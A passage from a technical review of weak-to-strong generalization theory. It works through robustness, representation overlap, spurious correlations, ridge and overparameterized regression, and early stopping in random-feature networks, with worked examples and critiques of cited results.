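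Lang and colleagues did not measure the term for inputs where the student isn't robust, so these bounds leave it out. For negative reviews, this term would cancel the predicted improvement if the student were non-robust on more than about a quarter of them. The measured expansion may also be too high, because five students can't represent the whole hypothesis class and finding the worst case exactly is intractable. The check shows that the conditions are plausible for a linear probe on good features, but it covers only one dataset with two classes, so it doesn't show how often they hold.

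### Which errors each account can correct

The rule also separates the two theories. It is fixed, so the posterior mean is the rule itself, and a student that matched it would have no gain. Yet the SentenceBERT probes made fewer than half as many mistakes as the rule on the negative reviews the rule covered. Robustness can explain this, but averaging over supervisors can't. The opposite case is a supervisor that mislabels a whole neighbourhood because of an accident in its training data. A robust student would learn that error, but averaging could remove it, because another supervisor might label the neighbourhood correctly.

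| Supervisor's error | Student that matches the average supervisor | Student that is robust between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between supervisors, scattered among correct labels | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| Varies between supervisors, fills a neighbourhood | Corrects it | Copies it |
| Shared by all supervisors, scattered among correct labels | Copies it | Corrects it |
| Shared by all supervisors, fills a neighbourhood | Copies it | Copies it |

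Random label errors belong in the first row, which fits the large improvement Burns and colleagues saw with them. A real supervisor's mistakes often come from a feature it lacks or misuses. These mistakes are closer to the last row because they are likely to recur in other supervisors of the same kind and affect many similar inputs.

Both premises are hard to establish in advance. The posterior mean depends on supervisors that nobody trained, and nothing in the training objective moves the student towards their average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mean generally can't be computed. Expansion depends on a neighbourhood that the researcher chooses, and measuring expansion requires true labels to identify the supervisor's mistakes.

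Robustness is also a property of the trained student, not of the data. Lang and colleagues' word-count student had the same reviews and paraphrases available, but it copied the rule on covered reviews, labeled all the rest negative, and scored 50.1%.

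## Overlap between representations and intrinsic dimension

Dong and colleagues build their theory on the supervisor's variance, the part of its error that comes from noise in its training labels. They argue that a student can outperform its supervisor, even when both models can represent the task, because the student's features can't express most of the noise the supervisor learned.

In their setting, the true labels are $y = f^*(x) + z$, where $z$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The supervisor is a ridgeless linear head fitted to $n$ of these labels. The student is a ridgeless linear head on its own features, fitted to $N$ weak labels. Three quantities describe the two models:

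- Approximation error. This is the lowest true loss that any linear head on a model's features can reach, written $\rho_w$ for the supervisor and $\rho_s$ for the student. The theory assumes that both are small compared with $\sigma^2$ and that the student's is the smaller.
- Intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which a model's features vary, written $d_w$ and $d_s$. A network may output 768 features, but if they are all combinations of 100 underlying quantities, its intrinsic dimension is 100.
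- Correlation dimension. This measures the overlap between the two sets of directions.

To define the overlap, let the columns of $V_s$ and $V_w$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the student's and the supervisor's directions. Then

$$d_{s\wedge w} = \lVert V_s^\top V_w\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The angles $\theta_i$ come from pairing the two most similar directions, one from each model, then the next most similar, and so on. A direction that both models share contributes 1 to the overlap, a pair at 60 degrees contributes 0.25, and a perpendicular pair contributes 0. The paper's introduction uses unsquared cosines, which would give 0.5 for the pair at 60 degrees, but the proof requires squared cosines. The overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions.

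The definition only makes sense if the two models' directions are comparable, so the theory assumes that both models' features are linear functions of the same uncorrelated quantities. The two models then share a direction if they compute the same quantity from each input.

### Noise in shared and unshared directions

For Gaussian features and $n > d_w + 1$, let

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}.$$

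The supervisor's variance is $v\,d_w$, and Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues gives the student's variance as $vD$, where

$$D = d_{s\wedge w} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,u, \qquad u = d_w - d_{s\wedge w}.$$

We can rescale the supervisor's features into $d_w$ uncorrelated quantities with variance 1. Fitting the noisy labels leaves a random error with variance $v$ in the weight on each quantity. Each error contributes $v$ to the supervisor's variance, for a total of $d_w v$.

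Each of the supervisor's directions splits into a part inside the student's space and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the inside parts add up to $d_{s\wedge w}$, and those of the perpendicular parts add up to $u$. The student can represent the noise in the inside parts, so it copies that noise in full, however many weak labels it is trained on.

The noise in the perpendicular parts is a fixed function of the input, but with Gaussian features it is independent of everything the student computes. Its values on the student's $N$ training inputs therefore behave like $N$ random numbers. A least-squares fit with $d_s$ features reproduces, on average, a fraction $d_s/N$ of the sum of their squares. With 100 features and 1,000 weak labels, the student copies a tenth of this noise on average.

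With unlimited weak labels and no approximation error, the expected gain is $v\,u$. This is the expected size of the error the student excludes, which equals the misfit for a linear head. The theory can therefore predict the misfit before anyone trains the student, which the misfit inequality cannot do.

The theorem applies to the loss on the $N$ inputs used to train the student. On new inputs with Gaussian features, the fraction $d_s/N$ becomes $d_s/(N-d_s-1)$. The change is small in the example above, from 0.100 to 0.111, but large when weak labels are scarce. On these new inputs, the student has less variance than its supervisor only once $N$ exceeds $2d_s+1$, rather than $d_s$ as in the theorem.

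### An example with 401 true labels

Suppose the student has 100 directions, the supervisor has 200, and there are 401 true labels and 1,000 weak labels. The factor $n-d_w-1$ is then 200. The table gives each model's variance in units of $\sigma^2$, with the approximation errors set to zero.

| Model | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Student trained on the 401 true labels | 0.333 | 0.333 |
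| Student trained on 1,000 weak labels | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| Student trained on unlimited weak labels | 0.050 | 0.450 |

At an overlap of 10, the student copies the noise in 10 directions and a tenth of the noise in the other 190, for a total of 29/200 = 0.145. It beats both its supervisor and the same strong model trained directly on the true labels. At an overlap of 90, the total is 101/200 = 0.505. The student still beats its supervisor, but training the strong model directly on the 401 true labels would work better, even if weak labels were unlimited. With 1,000 weak labels, weak supervision is the better choice only if the overlap is below about 52.

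Passing 401 labels through a worse model can make them more useful, because a student trained directly on the true labels fits their noise with all 100 of its directions. When the supervisor fits the noise first, most of it ends up in directions that the student lacks. The student can then average most of it away over the 1,000 extra inputs.

### Why more true labels can reduce the benefit

Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the performance gap recovered:

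$$\text{performance gap recovered} \;\ge\; \frac{v\,(d_w - D) - \rho_s}{L_w}, \qquad L_w = v\,d_w + \rho_w\,\frac{n-1}{n-d_w-1}.$$

Here $L_w$ is the supervisor's expected loss. When the approximation errors are negligible, the bound is $1 - D/d_w$. In the example, it is 85.5% at an overlap of 10 and 49.5% at an overlap of 90. The actual values are higher, about 92% and 53%, because the bound treats the ceiling's loss as zero.

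When the approximation errors are not negligible, more true labels weaken the guarantee. The next table uses an overlap of 10 and approximation errors of $0.05\sigma^2$ for the supervisor and $0.01\sigma^2$ for the student. The losses are again in units of $\sigma^2$.

| True labels | Supervisor's loss | Weakly trained student's loss, at most | Loss of student trained on the true labels | Guaranteed gap recovered |
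|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 1.100 | 0.255 | 0.347 | 77% |
| 2,201 | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 49% |
| 20,201 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.015 | None |

More labels reduce every loss in the table. But the only part of the supervisor's error they reduce is noise, which the student is already good at removing. The remaining error is mostly approximation error, and under the bound the student may inherit all of it. The strong model trained on true labels doesn't inherit this error, so it eventually overtakes the weakly trained one.

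Having very few true labels also hurts the weakly trained student. When $n$ is only slightly larger than $d_w$, the supervisor's variance is very large, and so is whatever part of it the student inherits. The guaranteed advantage over direct training is therefore largest at an intermediate number of true labels.

### Synthetic experiments

Dong and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial regression tasks with 20,000 Gaussian inputs, of which only the first 300 affected the target. The student's features covered inputs 1 to 100, and the supervisor's covered a block of 200 consecutive inputs, which the researchers shifted to change the overlap. They repeated each experiment 40 times, and the measured losses agreed with the predictions.

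With a noise variance of 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its supervisor and the directly trained strong model, given a moderate number of true labels and enough weak ones. The directly trained model overtook the student as the number of true labels grew. At an overlap of 90, the student outperformed only its supervisor. At a noise variance of 0.0004, about the size of the two approximation errors combined, the student sometimes did not outperform even its supervisor.

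A theory based on noise predicts this failure. If the true labels have little noise, the student has little variance to remove and may lose parts of the target that its supervisor had learned. A gain may still be possible without noise, since Wu and colleagues, in their paper on random-feature ridge regression, also identify conditions under which the student reduces its supervisor's bias.

The low-overlap experiment succeeded with a target that was tiny compared with the noise, which makes the result less encouraging. At an overlap of 10, the two models shared only inputs 91 to 100. At least one model was missing each of the other inputs that affected the target, so almost all of the target counted towards at least one model's approximation error. The two errors together were below 0.0004, so the target's mean square was at most about 0.0004, while the noise variance was 0.01.

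A model that always output zero would therefore have had a loss of at most about 0.0004. With the sample sizes in the worked example, noise alone would give the student a loss of 0.00145. The experiment confirms the variance formula, but the student beat its supervisor by adding less noise to a nearly constant target. Xu and colleagues' ridge regression result has the same weakness.

The problem is more general. If the overlap is zero, nothing that one model represents is available to the other, so

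$$\rho_s + \rho_w \ge \mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)^2\big].$$

Dong and colleagues describe weak supervision as working especially well when the overlap is zero and the approximation errors are small. By this inequality, the target must then be much smaller than the noise. Low overlap can still help when the signal is strong, but only if the few shared directions contain the target. In the worked example, all the numbers would stay the same if the two models shared exactly 10 directions and a target of any size lay within them.

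In the paper's illustration, one model might identify a car's make from the logo in a photograph and another from the shape of the body. Noise in what the second model learned about body shapes would appear random relative to the first model's logo features. But here too, the make must be a linear function of both models' features, so the two sets of features must share at least that direction.

### Ages, digits and film reviews

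The main experiment on real data used UTKFace, which contains 23,708 face photographs labelled with ages from 0 to 116. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, a network pretrained to match images with captions. The supervisors were five ResNets, which are image-recognition networks, with 18 to 152 layers. All the models were linear probes with a ridge penalty of only 0.000001. Dong and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of directions that captured more than 99% of the features' total variance.

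The performance gap recovered tended to be higher with the three largest ResNets as supervisors, whose intrinsic dimensions were above CLIP's 443, than with the two smallest, whose dimensions were 194 and 150. It fell as the number of true labels grew, and it rose with diminishing returns as the number of weak labels grew. With too many true labels, the student could do worse than CLIP trained directly on those labels.

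In a second experiment, the task was to classify whether a coloured handwritten digit was below 5. The student was a linear probe on DINOv2, another pretrained image network, and the supervisors were again ResNets. The four supervisors had similar intrinsic dimensions, between 117 and 128, so their overlaps were easier to compare. The student recovered more of the gap with the two supervisors that had the lower reported overlap.

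In the third experiment, models classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative, with full fine-tuning instead of linear probes. The student was Electra, a language model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were four small BERT models with 4 to 41 million. To apply the theory, Dong and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning behaves like fitting a linear head on fixed features, which here are the gradients of the model's output with respect to its weights. They measured intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that kept 90% of the full model's accuracy. It was 700 for Electra and between 4,000 and 8,500 for the supervisors. Here too, the gap recovered tended to be higher where the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's intrinsic dimension.

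In all three experiments, adding random noise to the true labels increased the gap recovered. This is good evidence that students remove random errors more easily than systematic ones. It doesn't show that low overlap is the reason, because Lang and colleagues' robust students would also correct random errors.

### What the measured overlaps contain

The experiments provide much weaker evidence about the role of overlap because of how Dong and colleagues measured it. CLIP outputs 768 features, while the ResNets output 512 or 2,048, so their directions lie in different spaces. Dong and colleagues used a random matrix to map one space to the other before calculating the overlap, and argue that this preserves the essential information.

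A random matrix can preserve the structure within each model's features. But it matches the two models' directions at random, so it destroys the information about which directions they share. The expected overlap therefore depends only on the intrinsic dimensions and the numbers of features. The reported overlaps for UTKFace follow this pattern almost exactly.

| Supervisor | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Reported overlap | 443 × intrinsic dimension ÷ smaller number of features | Overlap as a share of intrinsic dimension |
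|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 | 0.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 | 0.58 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 | 0.58 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 | 0.58 |

The last column has only two distinct levels, one for the ResNets with 512 features and one for those with 2,048. The experiment therefore compares narrow supervisors with wide ones, and the two groups also differ in depth and accuracy. Only the narrow supervisors have lower intrinsic dimensions than the student, so the experiment can't separate even the two explanations the paper offers.

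The digit experiment has the same problem. Its overlaps are within 8% of the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the larger number of features. The two supervisors with low overlap are again the ones with 2,048 features.

For the film reviews, each model's gradients were reduced to a common length by keeping a sample of the parameters. Parameters of different networks have no natural correspondence, so this matching is also arbitrary. The reported overlaps, from 81 for the smallest supervisor down to 8.5 for the largest, are within a factor of 1.4 of what random matching would give. They fall steadily as the supervisor grows, so an effect of the supervisor's size would look the same as an effect of overlap.

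Researchers could avoid the random matching by running both models on the same inputs and measuring how well each model's features predict the other's. A standard measure of this is the sum of the squared canonical correlations, which equals the overlap in the theorem's setting.

### Gaussian and low-rank features

The exact variance formula requires Gaussian features. For other distributions, Dong and colleagues state an upper bound of the same form, up to a constant factor. Their proof reuses a step from the Gaussian case that treats feature components along perpendicular directions as independent. In general, these components are only uncorrelated, and their sizes can still be related.

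Suppose a tenth of the photographs are unusual and almost all of the variation in both models' features comes from these. Even if the student's features and the supervisor's unshared noise were uncorrelated, both would be large on the same photographs. Only 100 of the 1,000 weak labels would then help much in averaging out the noise, and the student would copy about ten times the share of it that the formula predicts.

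The low-rank premise is also an idealization. Real features usually vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others. A fit with almost no penalty picks up as much noise from a direction with little variation as from one with a lot, because the variance formula depends on the number of directions, not on how much the features vary along each. The probes on UTKFace may therefore have fitted noise in many directions that the measured intrinsic dimension leaves out.

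A stronger ridge penalty would suppress these directions, and Dong and colleagues prove a version of their result for this case. It replaces the overlap with one that gives more weight to directions in which the features vary more. With the best penalties and many weak labels, the bound on the student's loss is proportional to the cube root of this overlap divided by $n$, so it still shrinks as the overlap falls. But the result doesn't include a lower bound on the supervisor's loss, so it doesn't prove a gain.

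The premise that approximation errors are small is the hardest to check on the real tasks, because the paper doesn't report those errors. It is most plausible where labels are very noisy. When labels are reliable, the supervisor's errors may come mainly from what its features can't express, and then the theorem guarantees little. The theorem also can't explain the improvement over Lang and colleagues' fixed word rule.

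### Different mixes of inputs

The theorem also assumes that the inputs with true labels and those with weak labels come from the same distribution. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that the student can lose its advantage when the two distributions differ.

The analysis covers tasks where something irrelevant usually accompanies the correct answer. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, but a minority have an unusual background. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the inputs with true labels and $\eta_u$ its share of the inputs with weak labels. Both models can represent the target exactly, but the supervisor has more features that mix the animal with the background.

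In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, there are unlimited weak labels, and half of the test inputs belong to the minority. In common units, the losses are then

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (0.5-\eta_\ell)^2 m, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 m,$$

where $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student always does better. This is the earlier result, since $p$ and 1 correspond to the supervisor's dimension and the overlap.

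Now suppose that $p = 3$, $m = 50$ and $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, so the supervisor's loss is 3.5. The student's loss is 1 if the weakly labelled inputs have the same mix, but 5.5 if only a tenth of them belong to the minority. More weak labels can't reduce the loss, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number.

A least-squares fit is most accurate near the average of its training data. The student in this example lacks the supervisor's background features, so it averages the weak labels over the backgrounds it sees and inherits the supervisor's error at that average background. If that average is far from the average in the supervisor's training data, the error is large and of the same kind for every weak label.

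Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes on five pretrained image networks and four datasets, including one of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. When the supervisor's training data had few minority examples, the average gain was positive if the weakly labelled data had equally few, but it shrank as they made the weakly labelled data more balanced. These experiments changed the data while keeping the pairs of models fixed, so they support the theory more directly than a comparison of different supervisors does.

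As a remedy, they also propose retraining the student on the weak labels it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, the confident subset tended to contain fewer minority examples, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's.

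## Linear regression models with many features

A student can improve on its supervisor even if both models have the same features. Suppose the features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The squared loss between two linear models is then the squared distance between their weights. Let the target's weights have squared length 1, and let the supervisor's weights be the target's plus independent random noise with expected squared length 0.5, so the supervisor's true loss is 0.5.

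With unlimited weak labels and no penalty, the student copies the supervisor. With a ridge penalty $\alpha$, it multiplies every weight by $c = 1/(1+\alpha)$, and its expected loss is

$$(1-c)^2 + 0.5\,c^2 .$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the student keeps two thirds of each weight. Its loss is 0.111 + 0.222 = 0.333, so the gain is 0.167. Shrinking removes the same share of the target and the noise. When that share is small, removing target adds to the loss in proportion to the square of the share, while removing noise reduces the loss roughly in proportion to the share itself. A little shrinkage therefore always helps here, and any $c$ between 1/3 and 1 gives a gain.

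This gain is unrelated to representation. The misfit theorem doesn't cover it either, because a ridge penalty violates its premises. The misfit happens to equal the gain at $c = 2/3$, but at $c = 1/3$ the misfit is 0.667 and the gain is zero.

### Why the errors can be computed exactly

Classical statistics usually fixes the number of features $d$ and lets the number of labels $n$ grow, which makes the noise in the fitted weights vanish. High-dimensional theory lets both grow while keeping the ratio $\gamma = d/n$ fixed, so the noise doesn't vanish. Random matrix theory then predicts how much the training inputs vary in each direction, and the loss converges to a value that doesn't depend on the particular sample.

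For example, if a ridgeless supervisor can represent the target and has more labels than features, the earlier formula for its loss approaches $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With a noise variance of $\sigma^2 = 1$ and three labels per feature, this limit is 0.5, as in the example above. With only 1.1 labels per feature, it is 10. If there are more features than labels, the model is overparameterized, and ridgeless regression picks the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly.

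### A supervisor with too little regularization

Moniri and Hassani analyse this setting with ridge penalties on both models and a finite number of weak labels. The target's weights are random, with no preferred direction. The best penalty for the supervisor is then $\sigma^2\gamma$, which is 1/3 in the example and lowers the supervisor's loss from 0.5 to 0.303.

They prove that no student ridge penalty can produce a gain over a supervisor whose own penalty is optimal or larger. At the optimal penalty, the supervisor's weights are the average of all possible targets, with each target counted in proportion to its probability given the true labels. No estimate from those labels has a lower expected squared error, and the student has no other information about the target. If the supervisor's penalty is larger than optimal, its weights are already too small, and the student's penalty only shrinks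 them further.

If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the result depends on the number of weak labels. With more weak labels than features, any small enough student penalty gives a gain. With fewer weak labels than features, the student also misses part of the target, so it gains only if the supervisor is noisy enough and the student's penalty is within a certain range. For the ridgeless supervisor in the example, the formulas put the student's lowest possible loss at 0.379 with two weak labels per feature and 0.464 with one. Below about 0.89 weak labels per feature, no student penalty gives a gain.

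The student is "strong" only because it applies a penalty that the supervisor should have used. Even with unlimited weak labels, the student's best loss is 0.333, which is higher than the 0.303 the supervisor could have reached by itself.

In a second model, the student has a better-aligned penalty. It leaves one direction in weight space almost unpenalized, and this direction has correlation $\zeta$ with the target. Moniri and Hassani interpret it as something the student learned in pretraining. Compared with an ordinary ridge penalty of the same size, the student's loss is lower by $\zeta^2$ times a quantity that is never negative. For the ridgeless supervisor and unlimited weak labels, the loss becomes

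$$(1-\zeta^2)(1-c)^2 + 0.5\,c^2 .$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the best loss falls from 0.333 to 0.209. This student can also improve on a supervisor with the best ridge penalty. With a correlation of 1, it could reduce that supervisor's loss from 0.303 to about 0.092. The remaining error comes from the supervisor's shrinkage, which the student can't undo.

The key assumption in this model is that the student starts with some information about the target before training on any weak labels. At a correlation of 1, this information determines everything about the target except its sign and length, so the weak labels have to supply only one number. In simulations with 500 features and an optimally penalized supervisor, students gained when the correlation was high but not when it was low. Both of these models keep the features fixed, whereas training changes them in Moniri and Hassani's third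 model.

### The best labels for an overparameterized student

In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) ask which labels would be best for training a ridgeless student with more features than training examples. They mainly compare this student with an identical one trained on the same number of true labels, rather than with the supervisor.

The features have different variances $\lambda_i$. A student with $n$ examples recovers only a share of each weight behind its labels,

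$$1-\zeta_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}, \qquad \sum_i (1-\zeta_i) = n .$$

The second equation determines $\tau$. The student therefore recovers more of the weight on a high-variance feature than on a low-variance one. (Here $\zeta_i$ is the share it misses, not a correlation.) Because the student fits every label exactly, it also has to explain the part it misses with other features, and this acts as extra noise. If the true weights are $\beta_i$ and the labels come from weights $b_i$, its loss approaches

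$$\sum_i \lambda_i\big[(1-\zeta_i)b_i-\beta_i\big]^2 + \frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\zeta_i^2b_i^2\Big), \qquad \Omega=\frac1n\sum_i(1-\zeta_i)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of any noise in the student's labels. Minimizing this expression gives the best supervisor. The table uses $\Omega = 0.5$ and gives each feature's contribution to the loss as a multiple of its contribution to the target's mean square, $\lambda_i\beta_i^2$.

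| Share of the weight recovered | Best supervisor's weight ÷ true weight | Loss with the best weight | Loss with the true weight | Loss with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 1 |

The best supervisor exaggerates the weights of features that the student learns well and understates the others, because the student shrinks what it learns. In the last row, teaching the true weight is worse than leaving the feature out, because the student learns little of it and the rest becomes noise. If the supervisor can only keep or discard features, it should discard those for which $1-\zeta_i^2$ is below $\Omega$. This rule depends on the variances and the number of examples but not on how much a feature matters for the target.

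When the variances fall as $1/i^2$ and there are very many features, the best supervisor exaggerates roughly the first $0.64n$ features, and the best selection keeps roughly the first $0.99n$. A student with less data should therefore learn from a simpler supervisor.

Ildiz and colleagues also prove two limits on this benefit. True labels are the best choice if the student has more examples than features, or if all the features have the same variance. When the variances and the target's signal both decay as powers of $i$, even the best supervisor doesn't change the scaling law, which is the rate at which the loss falls as $n$ grows. For example, if the variances fall as $i^{-2}$ and the signal as $i^{-1.5}$, the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with either kind of label, so halving it takes four times as many examples. But Wu, Chen and colleagues find better rates for random features, where they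 can tune the ridge penalty and the networks' widths.

Ildiz and colleagues call the supervisor with discarded features weak because it has fewer features than the student. But this student always does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor has the exact weights on the features it keeps, so its only error comes from the ones it discards. The student has that error too, plus its own errors on the kept features. The theorem therefore shows that training on weak labels can work better than training on true ones, but it does not show a student outperforming its supervisor. It assumes a supervisor built from the true weights, while a second theorem gives the loss when the supervisor instead learns from a finite number of true labels.

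Ildiz and colleagues got the opposite result with neural networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images labelled by three small convolutional networks. The student was more accurate than its supervisor in all three cases but never matched a ResNet-50 trained on true labels. They suggest that the small networks don't select features the way the theory requires.

### Fitting wrong labels without learning the errors

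A ridgeless student with more features than weak labels fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones. It can still do better than its supervisor on new inputs if it fits the errors with many small features that barely affect its other predictions. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

In an example from Xue and colleagues, one of the student's features equals the target, while the supervisor's version of that feature contains noise. The supervisor outputs 0.6 times the target plus noise, and its loss is 0.4. The student fits that noise on the training inputs using many small, unrelated features. These features contribute almost nothing on new inputs, so the student's output there is about 0.6 times the target, with a loss of 0.16.

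In that example, the student has no feature that carries the supervisor's noise. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, instead give the student all of its supervisor's features, up to a change of scale. The task is binary classification, and the sign of a single feature determines the true class. The supervisor trains on $n$ true labels, and the student trains on $m = n^u$ weak labels, where $u > 1$.

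Their data follow a "spiked" model, in which a few favoured features have a much higher variance than the rest. The student has $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ are favoured, including the one that determines the class. The favoured variance is about $n^{p-q-r}$, and the other variances are close to 1. The supervisor's features follow the same pattern with parameters $p_w$, $q_w$ and $r_w$. Under some further limits on $u$, Wu and Sahai state that the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

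$$u > q_w+r_w-\min\{1-r,\;p+1-2(q+r)\}$$

and approaches 50%, the level of random guessing, if $u$ is below this value.

Suppose both models have $n^3$ features and favour only the one that determines the class, which has variance $n^{1.5}$ in the student and $n^{0.9}$ in the supervisor. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, but the student's approaches 100% if it trains on between $n^{1.1}$ and $n^{1.5}$ weak labels.

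This is possible because even a nearly random supervisor's labels are slightly correlated with the decisive feature. The student's score for a new input is a multiple of that feature plus noise from all the others. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the feature term to the noise, the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan\lambda$, which is 53% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% at $\lambda = 1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 10$. More weak labels increase $\lambda$, because their small correlations with the decisive feature add up while most of the errors spread over a very large number of other features.

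However, the threshold for failure can't be correct in general. Suppose both models have the same $n^3$ features, and the decisive one has variance $n^{1.05}$. By Wu and Sahai's result for true labels, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 100%. The threshold is $u = 1.85$, so a student trained on $n^{1.5}$ of these almost perfect labels should guess at random. Yet the same model would succeed with only $n$ true labels. The error probably arises because the proof outline normalizes the supervisor's weights without accounting for the features' different variances, which understates how much information its labels carry. Correcting this should lower the threshold and leave the success result intact. But Wu and Sahai also use the threshold to argue that a model can't improve on random guessing by training on its own labels, so that claim is in doubt too.

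The student is strong in this model because the decisive feature stands out more in its representation than in the weak teacher's. The result assumes that a single high-variance feature determines the class. Wu and Sahai argue that the sharp jump in accuracy essentially requires this assumption, and that real labels rarely align so closely with a model's features. In their simulations with $n = 50$, the student's accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels grew.

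### A shortage of weak labels

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, the student and supervisor use the same features and ridgeless training. The student can outperform its supervisor only if there are fewer weak labels ($m$) than features ($p$). In that case, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the $m$ directions spanned by its training inputs. If $m$ is at least $p$, it keeps all of the weights and so copies its supervisor.

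If all the features have the same variance, this loss of information usually hurts. With half as many weak labels as features, the student from the opening example would keep half of the noise and lose half of the target's squared length, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A ridge penalty is gentler because it shrinks every direction a little instead of removing some entirely.

If the variances differ, the student keeps more of the supervisor's weights on high-variance features, where the supervisor's estimates are more reliable. Zeinalpour and Najafi study the case where the variance of feature $i$ falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with random target weights of equal expected size and a supervisor that also has fewer labels than features. When $m$ grows in proportion to $p$, they find a gain for every $m/p$ below 1 if $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.41, a gain also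 requires $m/p$ to exceed a threshold. They tested the predictions with 400 features and 200 true labels.

| $\alpha$ | Noise variance | Weak labels that give a gain, predicted | Weak labels that give a gain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 to 399 | 18 to 399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 | 1 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 to 399 | 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 3 and 29 to 399 | 1 to 2 and 30 to 399 |

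In the last row, a very small number of weak labels helps because the supervisor's error is concentrated in a few high-variance directions. Near the top of each range, the gain shrinks towards zero as the student comes closer to copying its supervisor.

The supervisor in this model is ridgeless and trained on noisy labels, so it is under-regularized, as in Moniri and Hassani's first model. A supervisor with the best ridge penalty would have the lowest expected loss of any linear estimate from its true labels, and this student couldn't improve on it. The shortage of weak labels thus acts as the student's penalty.

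The second model gives the student more features than its supervisor and removes the label noise. Each feature is a random combination of all the inputs, and only the high-variance inputs affect the target. One simulation used 400 inputs, 20 of which affected the target. The supervisor had 16 features and the student had 320. The formulas predict a gain with 45 to 143 weak labels, none with 144 to 648, and a gain again above 648.

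In the lower range, the number of weak labels limits how much of the supervisor's error the student can copy. At around 320 labels, the student has about as many labels as features, and its fit becomes unstable. In the upper range, the number of features limits the copying instead, because 320 random combinations of 400 inputs can't represent every function of those inputs. Extra labels then only reduce estimation error. Zeinalpour and Najafi call whichever resource is scarcer the "active bottleneck". If the student had more than 400 features and more than 400 weak labels, it would copy its supervisor exactly.

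In this model, a student can outperform its supervisor only if it has more features than the supervisor. The result also depends on the target using only high-variance inputs. If the target used the low-variance inputs instead, the same bottleneck would remove mostly signal.

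## Random-feature networks and early stopping

A student with enough features and weak labels to copy its supervisor exactly can still avoid doing so if its training stops early. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study this case with two-layer networks of the form

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\sigma(u_i^\top x).$$

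Each of the $m$ hidden units computes one feature by taking a weighted sum of the inputs, with random weights $u_i$, and applying a fixed function $\sigma$ such as ReLU. Training changes only the outer weights $w_i$, so the network is a linear head on random features. The student has far more units than the supervisor, and neither network is pretrained.

The supervisor trains on unlimited true labels without noise, so it learns the most accurate function its features can express, and its only error comes from having too few features. The student starts from zero and trains by gradient descent on the supervisor's outputs for unlimited inputs. An infinitely wide student that trains for long enough reproduces the supervisor, with zero misfit and zero gain, so any misfit has to come from stopping early.

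The student's extra width still matters. A student with the supervisor's features couldn't improve on the supervisor at any stopping time, because the supervisor is already the best function in that class. In the earlier models where the student and supervisor shared their features, the gain came from noise in the supervisor's training labels, but this model has no label noise.

### Which directions training fits first

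An infinitely wide student has a set of orthogonal functions $e_1, e_2, \dots$, its eigendirections, into which we can split any function it can learn. Each has an eigenvalue $\psi_i$, which measures how much the random features vary along that direction on average. Gradient descent closes the distance between the student's component and the supervisor's at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. After training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size, when steps are small), the student is

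$$f_s^{(t)}=\sum_i \big(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\,\langle f_w,e_i\rangle\, e_i ,$$

where $\langle f_w,e_i\rangle$ is the supervisor's component in direction $i$. The student learns high-eigenvalue directions first, so it gains if the target lies in those directions and the supervisor's error lies in low-eigenvalue ones.

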